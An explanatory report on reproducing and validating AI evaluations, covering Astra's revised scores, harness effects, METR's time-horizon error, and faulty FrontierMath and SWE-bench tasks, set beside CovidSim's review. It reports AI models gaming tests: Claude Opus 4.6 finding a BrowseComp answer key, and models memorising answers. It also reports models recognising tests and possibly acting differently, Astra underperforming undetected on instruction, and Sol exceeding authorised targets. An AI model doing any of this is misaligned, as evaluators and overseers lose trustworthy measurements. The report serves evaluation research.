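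For a statistical reproduction, the auditor has the same checkpoint attempt the same tasks again, with the same harness, settings and grader, and checks whether the new score differs from the original by more than chance would allow. To do this, the auditor needs to know how many tasks and attempts the original score came from. For an independent reproduction, the auditor writes new tasks, a new harness and a new grader for the same ability. The two scores can differ, but they should lead to the same conclusion, such as whether the model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

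### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from random variation. OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and reposted it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune and found that several scores had changed. Some changed again over the next two days. OpenAI said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores.

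| Test and model | First version | After the post returned | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Exploits for recent browser flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Advanced mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Advanced mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |

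GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was a competitor from Anthropic. Fable's mathematics score was 83% for part of 4 September, then returned to its original value.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because developers are often still adjusting the checkpoint, harness and grading in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what they had changed whenever they revise a score.

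Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company could do this quickly and that it would help its marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

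A reader would need that number to assess OpenAI's explanation. The fall from 4.2% to 2% is small in percentage points but halves the rate. If the test had 100 items, two runs of the same model could easily differ this much by chance. With 1,000 items, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of runs.

The rates for Astra and Sol fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then both returned to exactly their earlier values. Independent noise would be unlikely to do this. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed something that affected both models, such as the grader or the selection of items, and later restored the old results. The change also raised Sol's rate relative to Astra's, from about three times as high in the first version to nearly five times in the second.

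The evidence for benchmaxxing is mixed. Most of the revisions made Astra look better at first, but OpenAI reversed the largest ones within two days, and it also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health test. A mix-up between different sets of results would explain these changes about equally well. Outsiders could have decided between the two explanations if OpenAI had published a dated note with each change.

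OpenAI did explain the browser-exploit score, which had doubled and then gone back. In a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company attributes the 5.5% to the test's 300-turn limit and adds that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI had told Forlini that the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Under either explanation, the score depended on a setting, and repeating the test with that setting unchanged would not have shown how much it affected the result.

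### One model, two harnesses

The largest gap in Astra's results was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the outside organisation that created the test, ran it and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features of OpenAI's own software. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

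The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long. The choice of harness affected scores far more than how long the model was allowed to think. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

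OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argued that these settings better match how people use the model in OpenAI's products.

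ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a common, minimal interface for comparing models from different companies. Both sides have a point, because a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's software cares about the higher score, while someone comparing models under equal conditions needs the lower one. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed this, but many reports, including TNW's first article, repeated the comparison without the footnote. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

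Astra's two scores could both be correct. When two independently written harnesses give different results, one may have a bug, or they may be measuring different things. An auditor would have to find out which before reporting a defect.

The stronger harness is usually the relevant one for a test of dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the tools that work best. If a developer tested a model's hacking skills with a harness that threw away the model's reasoning after every step, outsiders could repeat the test exactly and get the same misleadingly low score.

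## Validity: why a program that runs correctly can still mislead

A harness that throws away a model's reasoning may do exactly what its programmers intended and still produce a misleading score. Checking that code does what its programmers intended doesn't establish validity, which is whether what they intended is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. Rice and colleagues kept the two questions apart by using separate names, CovidSim for the code and IBMIC for the epidemiological model it implements. A programmer can check the code against a description of the model, but checking the model takes evidence about the virus and about how people behave.

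Report 9's main setting for R0, 2.4, shows how much can depend on the evidence for an input. Suppose a set of measures prevents 65% of infections. Each case then infects 2.4 × 0.35 = 0.84 other people, and the epidemic shrinks. If the true R0 is 3.5, each case infects about 1.2 people under the same measures, and the epidemic grows. The program could be free of bugs either way, because the user supplies R0.

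### 940 inputs

The team that reran the original program on Azure spent most of its effort on this second question. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, led the study and published it in 2021. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020) describes their technique, which is standard in weather forecasting. Forecasters run many simulations with slightly different inputs and look at the spread of the results.

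The researchers traced uncertainty in CovidSim's output to its parameters, its structure and the scenario. Parameters are numbers such as the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Structure means the processes the model includes and the equations that describe them. If the model leaves out a process that matters, changing its parameters may not make up for it. The scenario is the situation being modelled, including R0, the public health measures and the triggers that start and stop them. The researchers concentrated on the parameters, took the structure as given, and repeated the analysis for two scenarios to see how much the choice of scenario mattered.

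CovidSim's input files held 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulations of COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers picked 60 to examine in exploratory rounds. They kept the 19 that their sampling method had selected at least once for closer study. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in it as equally likely. For example, the contact rate within households after schools close could be up to 20% above or below its usual setting. These ranges were judgements, and wider ones would have produced a wider spread of results.

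Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. The researchers started with very few values and added more only for the inputs that changed the output most, so they needed about 3,000 runs per scenario on a supercomputer in Poznań. Both scenarios combined all four of Report 9's suppression measures, the package closest to what Britain did, but they differed in R0 and in the intensive care triggers.

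### Which inputs mattered, and by how much

To compare the inputs, the researchers calculated Sobol indices. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from varying that input alone. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Suppose a model's death toll depends only on the strength of distancing and the delay before sick people isolate. Averaged over all possible delays, the toll has a standard deviation of 3,000 deaths as distancing varies. Averaged over all strengths of distancing, it has a standard deviation of 1,000 as the delay varies. The variances are 9 million and 1 million. If the total variance is 10 million, dividing by it gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1. If the total is 12.5 million, the indices are 0.72 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.2 comes from interaction between the inputs. For instance, slow isolation might do more harm when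 distancing is weak.

Three inputs to CovidSim accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the latent period, the delay before case isolation and the effectiveness of social distancing. The latent period mattered most, but only briefly at the start of the epidemic. The other two describe how people respond to public health measures, which nobody could know with much confidence in March 2020.

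The team also measured how much the program amplified uncertainty. It calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each input and for the output, then divided the output's coefficient by the inputs' average. If an input averages 5 days with a standard deviation of 1 day, and the projected toll averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 6,000, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.6. The ratio is 3, so the output is three times as uncertain as the input, relative to its size.

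| | Strict triggers | Loose triggers |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start / stop distancing and closures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Variance due to the three main inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Average coefficient of variation, inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average coefficient of variation, deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Ratio | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The higher ratio, which CWI reported as amplification of "up to 300%", reflects the combined effect of varying all 19 inputs at once. It doesn't mean that a 10% error in one input becomes a 30% error in deaths, although "300%" makes the program sound that unstable. Multiplying 19 equally uncertain numbers together would give a ratio of more than four. CovidSim's ratios are unremarkable for a calculation with so many uncertain inputs, but they are a good reason not to present its output as a single number.

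With strict triggers, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths, but the average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that. Report 9's figure lay near the bottom of the range containing the middle 68% of outcomes, and there was a small chance of a toll five or six times as high. With loose triggers, a single run with the usual settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but reasonable changes to the inputs could cut that to less than 200 days under the same policy.

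Even this wide spread did not capture the recorded British deaths. They were clearly higher than the strict-trigger projections, and the loose-trigger projections came closer but still missed. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggested that the real one had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Adjusting the intensive care triggers to fit the data did not fix the mismatch. Much of the error therefore probably came from the scenario or the model's structure, outside the 19 inputs that the team had varied.

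The researchers noted that Ferguson and colleagues had not claimed their settings would match the death counts of the following months. Ferguson's team had mainly argued that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A toll of 17,000 instead of 8,700 under full suppression supports that argument just as well. Peter Coveney of UCL, who led the project behind the study, said the uncertainty was "not a reason to disregard modelling".

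Chance can widen the range further. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (Penn, Laydon and colleagues, 2022) simulated the first weeks of the British epidemic without using the known death count. It found that, with both chance and uncertain parameters included, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths by 16 March. CovidSim's totals varied by only about 5% between seeds, probably because Imperial had matched the start of its simulations to the deaths reported by 14 March, which removes much of the early variation due to chance.

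### A better fit in hindsight

Rice and colleagues also compared CovidSim with the recorded deaths and reached a more favourable verdict. They set the simulations to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and tried several values of R0. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best. Report 9 had used values no higher than 2.6, and Rice and colleagues concluded that the model would have given a good forecast if Imperial had started with about 3.5. In their view, the lack of better values in early March was not a failure of the model.

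This helps explain the UCL and CWI result. That team fixed R0 at 2.4 or 2.6 in each set of runs, so its simulations did not include the values that the Edinburgh group found fitted best. Both groups also concluded that the epidemic had started earlier than Imperial thought.

Rice and colleagues chose R0 after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledged that changing other scenario settings could also have fitted the data. Their result shows that the model can reproduce the first wave, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the model in March to predict that wave.

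The low R0 also affected some of Report 9's figures far more than others. More than 80% of the population caught the virus in the unmitigated scenario, so even if everyone had caught it, the toll of 510,000 deaths would have risen by less than a quarter. The projections for suppression were much more sensitive to R0, because a higher value can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one.

The finding that school closures could increase total deaths depended on a different kind of assumption. In these simulations the main measures ended after three months and no vaccine arrived, so suppressing the first wave left more people open to infection later. Rice and colleagues found that adding general social distancing to case isolation and household quarantine raised total deaths for the same reason. They also tested the objection that children kept at home would infect older relatives, but raising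 the infection rate at home to an extremely high level made little difference.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9* collects responses to the study. Matt Keeling, an epidemiologist at Warwick, did not dispute the basic science but stressed that the result came from letting a second wave run uncontrolled. Mark Woolhouse of Edinburgh called the scenario "probably unrealistic" and warned against reading the result as a prediction. Britain reimposed measures that autumn and began vaccinating in December.

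The direction of the effect may still have been right for Britain. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later modelling study of 74 countries using data from 2020 to 2022, gives a median estimate that closing schools increased British deaths by 7%. Its estimate for Thailand is a 73% reduction. However, neither study had data on what would have happened if Britain had kept its schools open.

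Imperial's spokesperson said the Edinburgh study confirmed that the modelling was "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". The study supported the claim of reproducibility, but its evidence on whether the conclusions were sound was more mixed, because it also found that Report 9's R0 had been too low.

### What reading the code could not reveal

Denim's review and most of the replies to it were about seeds, threads and tests, but the larger uncertainty in CovidSim's results came from its assumptions. New seeds and the clean-up of the code mostly changed projected total deaths by about 5% or less. Varying 19 inputs within plausible ranges nearly doubled the average projected death toll in one scenario and allowed for tolls several times higher.

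Someone reading CovidSim line by line would see that it uses R0 correctly, but not whether 2.4 was the right value. Careful reading can uncover a hidden assumption, such as the loop that skips hotels, but someone has to change it and rerun the program to find out whether it matters. The UCL and CWI team could do this on a large scale only because Imperial had released the code, as Coveney acknowledged. AI forecasting code is also suited to such experiments, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has analysed its own assumptions in a similar way.

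### When is a dangerous-capability test valid?

A test of dangerous capabilities is valid if its score reflects what people could do with the model. The most familiar threat is weak prompting or poor tools, which make a model look less capable than it is. Refusals, restrictive harnesses and the wording of a question can have the same effect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use by showing them transcripts and asking which was which. On its scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A fixed set of questions, which earlier researchers had chosen because they worked well on one model, understated other models' ability by up to 0.08 compared with questions picked for each model.

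Tasks can also be unrepresentative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination). So it built a new set from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The results on the new set are much better evidence of real ability than the perfect score, though they cover only one piece of software.

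A model can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model guessed from the style of the questions that it was being tested, worked out which test it was taking, and found and used the answer key. Its score no longer measured only the research BrowseComp was designed to test. A grader could have marked every answer correctly without revealing the problem.

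### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which threatens the validity of safety evaluations. CovidSim's reviewers never had to consider this threat, because a virus behaves the same whether or not anyone is modelling it.

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how test-like 746 transcripts were, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model will rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than that developer's older models. These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, but a model may never make that judgment in the middle of a task.

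Developers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, which can badly understate how often it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

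Anthropic has also looked for signs that its models recognize when they are being tested, using a technique that translates their internal activity into text. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test involving destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations.

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects validity only if it changes what the model does, and the results on that vary. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tried. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested. But Donnelly and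 colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. An evaluator can't assume that any of these results applies to a new model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with invented numbers. A developer will accept a model if it schemes in at most 10% of cases, and the model schemes in 5% of tests. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and the model passes when it should fail. They also prove that no one can detect such a gap from an average score. If half the situations are test-like and half are ordinary, a model that behaves well only in the test-like ones has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

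A similar doubt applies to one of Astra's most striking results. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives test recognition as a reason to distrust this result, and its author "cannot rule out" that Astra is faking good behaviour. That is a weak claim, since hardly any test could rule it out. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider the result alongside its findings on test recognition.

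A model that recognizes an evaluation could also lower its capability score by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This shows that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it would do so without instructions.

Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail and murder. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had often recognised the scenarios as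 tests. The scenarios were all variants of three stories, so the model probably recognised many more without saying so.

Better tools for reading models' internal activity might eventually solve this problem, but Donnelly and colleagues found that current ones are unreliable. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified its situation as a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tested whether three kinds of tools, given no information about the symbol's meaning, could predict from the model's internal activity when it would appear. None consistently did better than chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. An auditor with the evaluation code, the model and every saved reply might therefore still be unable to tell which replies the model produced after detecting that it was in a test.

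## Errors found in AI evaluation and forecasting code

Between February and June 2026, OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each reported errors in a widely used measurement of what AI can do. METR's error was in its statistical code, while the others were in tasks and graders, which are also parts of evaluation code. In 2025, a pseudonymous critic reviewed the code of AI 2027, a well-known forecast, much as Denim had reviewed CovidSim's.

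### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person who is new to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters rely on it heavily. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, the presenter Tim Scarfe said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, had called it probably the most important single piece of evidence about AI timelines.

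METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no such times for a task, a researcher usually estimates how long the task would take a person. Each model then attempts each task several times.

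To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the model's chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds: p/(1 − p) equals (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are even and p is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. If β is 1.2, the curve is steeper and the chances are 95% and 30%.

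METR meant to choose the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, a standard method called maximum likelihood, but its code did something slightly different until 3 March 2026.

### A penalty on steep curves

Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a note for METR on 20 March. The code scored each candidate curve by how well it fitted the results, multiplied that score by 10, and then subtracted β². Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. This one pulled β towards zero, the value at which task length has no effect on success, so every fitted curve came out a little flatter than the data supported.

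Flattening a curve tilts it around the region where most of the evidence lies. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so that region is above the 50% point. Suppose the results fix the curve at 70% success on three-hour tasks. With a β of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 12.3 hours, and with a β of 0.54, it reaches 50% at 14.4 hours. The 10% lower slope raises the 50% horizon by 17%, although the model has not completed any more tasks. It also lowers the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, from 73 minutes to 66.

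A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its curve tilts around a point below 50% and its horizon gets shorter. METR's results followed this pattern. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons.

For years the distortion was small, because each model failed many long tasks and those failures constrained the far end of the curve. By early 2026 the best models were completing many of METR's longest tasks. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of the task lengths at which these models would fail, and the penalty had more influence on the curve. METR's Beth Barnes and David Rein discussed the measure's weaknesses in the interview, and METR's account of this weakness ended with the advice to "always look at your data on a graph".

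METR fixed the error by changing the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. At that pace, a 20% cut in the time horizon equals about six weeks of progress. The cut is also small compared with the long-run trend. If GPT-2 had a horizon of about three seconds in 2019, the rise to 12 hours took nearly 14 doublings, and the mistake amounts to a third of a doubling.

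Still, this was a more serious kind of error than CovidSim's seed bug, whose effects cancelled out over many runs. METR's penalty always raised the estimates for the strongest models and lowered those for the weakest, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. More attempts at the same tasks would not have weakened the penalty, because the code fitted the curve to each task's success rate without giving extra weight to tasks with more attempts.

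### Who found it

On 3 March, METR recorded the correction in one line of the update log for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It had added Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose figure depends most on such choices, eleven days earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among its winter outputs, next to its new research. In these documents and in Barry's note, METR does not name the person who noticed the mistake.

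An outsider could have found the penalty, because METR's original paper linked to the analysis code, and by the end of January 2026 METR had also published the data for both versions of its task suite. A critic writing in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* went through the repository to check which tasks had public solutions. Gus Hamilton, whose work Barry cites, fitted a different family of curves, from survival analysis, to the data. But there is no evidence that either of them, or any other outside reader, noticed the penalty.

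The mistake seems to have been in the public code for most of a year. Anyone could read it, but critics of the time horizon had more obvious things to question, such as the choice of tasks and of the people who attempted them. A reader who opened the file would have seen an ordinary statistical setting, and could have recognised it as a mistake only by knowing that METR had not intended it or by testing what happened without it.

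### How far reasonable choices move the figure

Barry wrote that one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others", and then tested the rest of the analysis. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
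| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on short tasks reduce the horizon by a quarter, which seems paradoxical. The cause is the same one that made the penalty harmful. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures steepens the curve and moves the 50% point back to shorter tasks. Barry tried several other curves that are less sensitive to such failures. For recent models, they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

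The adjustment for noise deals with errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because upward errors help put them at the top of the list, so a model that completes them looks better than it is. Barry deliberately added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He regarded the result as very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

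The fall to 7 hours 11 minutes came from leaving out 34 tasks, about 15% of the suite, whose statements and solutions are public. This changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few tasks from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of these tasks 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor.

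This might suggest that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry noted that Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation problems, and suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the figure. His explanation is plausible, but it gives reason to doubt the figure's precision.

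None of these alternatives corrects a defect, and several change the figure more than the defect did. CovidSim's assumptions also mattered more than its bugs. METR had published wide error margins all along. In a January note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors reminded readers that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

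These margins mainly reflect the choice of tasks, and the penalty error was well within them. That makes the error less serious for anyone who used the range, but harder to notice for anyone checking whether the results looked reasonable. The range doesn't protect people who quote only the central figure. Even the interviewer, who had read Barry's note, told METR's researchers that a different curve would raise the 50% horizons by about 35%. Barry had found that the alternatives would lower them by up to that much. METR replied that such differences were small compared with the error bars, and nobody corrected the interviewer's mistake about the direction.

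Barry's checks also showed that some regularisation would have helped, but METR's code pulled the models' slopes towards zero instead of towards their average. He tested each method by leaving out one family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The best predictions came from giving all models the same slope, which is an extreme form of pulling each slope towards the average. Reviewers who find such a penalty by reading the code still need experiments with the data to choose its replacement.

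### FrontierMath's answer key

Epoch AI's error was much larger, at least as a share of the test. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The model can reason at length and run programs before submitting a short piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

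Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest set, and removed another 12 across the two sets. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems needed correction or removal, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

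Scores rose across the board after the audit, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to the announcements collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Correcting faulty reference answers would have this effect, because a faulty answer causes correct solutions to be marked wrong and rarely earns points for incorrect ones, which are unlikely to match it by chance.

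The errors also lowered strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Suppose, as the worst case, that all 147 errors made it impossible to score the point. A model able to solve 10% of the problems would have scored about 6%, and one able to solve 90% would have scored about 52%. The models would still have ranked in the right order, but the gap between them would have shrunk from 80 percentage points to 46. Over time, progress would have seemed to slow as models approached the ceiling created by the errors. These errors understated the strongest models' abilities, whereas METR's mistake overstated them. Understating them is more dangerous when evaluators are deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

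Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors. Only twelve problems are public, because models could learn the others in training if they were published. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, while other developers see only the scores. Epoch AI deserves credit for listing the number of changes in each set and keeping the first version available for comparison, but readers still have to trust that the new answers are right.

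### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI had a personal stake in checking SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because it had produced the "Verified" version in 2024. It did so because the original benchmark had too many unfair tasks. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to a task, and OpenAI kept 500.

In each task, the model reads a report of a bug in an open-source project and changes the code to fix it. Automated tests that the model can't see then grade the change. Some tests fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Most of the code, bug reports and tests come from the project's own history. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to judge every possible fix fairly.

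By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

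In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a model that solves the problem fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 26, the tests checked for additional work that the bug report didn't describe. One bug report describes a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had assorted faults.

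The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though OpenAI did not review 362 of the benchmark's tasks. That was still enough to make comparisons of leading models unreliable. If no model could pass the faulty tasks legitimately, the highest possible score was 83.6%, less than three points above the record. When the best models scored 30%, the same faults would have accounted for only a small part of their failures.

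Some models were passing tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task never explicitly specified, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

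The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. Unfair tests can fail a model that works out its own solution, while a model that has memorized the original passes. The benchmark could therefore rank a model that has memorized more of the projects above one that is better at programming. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

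However, its audit looked only at tasks that a model often fails. This will turn up tests that reject good work, but seldom tests that accept bad work. In March, METR found that about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have been merged into the project. Maintainers can turn down a working fix for other reasons, such as style, so those fixes weren't necessarily wrong, but a pass is weaker evidence of useful work than it appears. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

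OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to replace Verified. It had checked Pro for memorised answers and found far fewer than in Verified, but it audited the tasks only later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results of that audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

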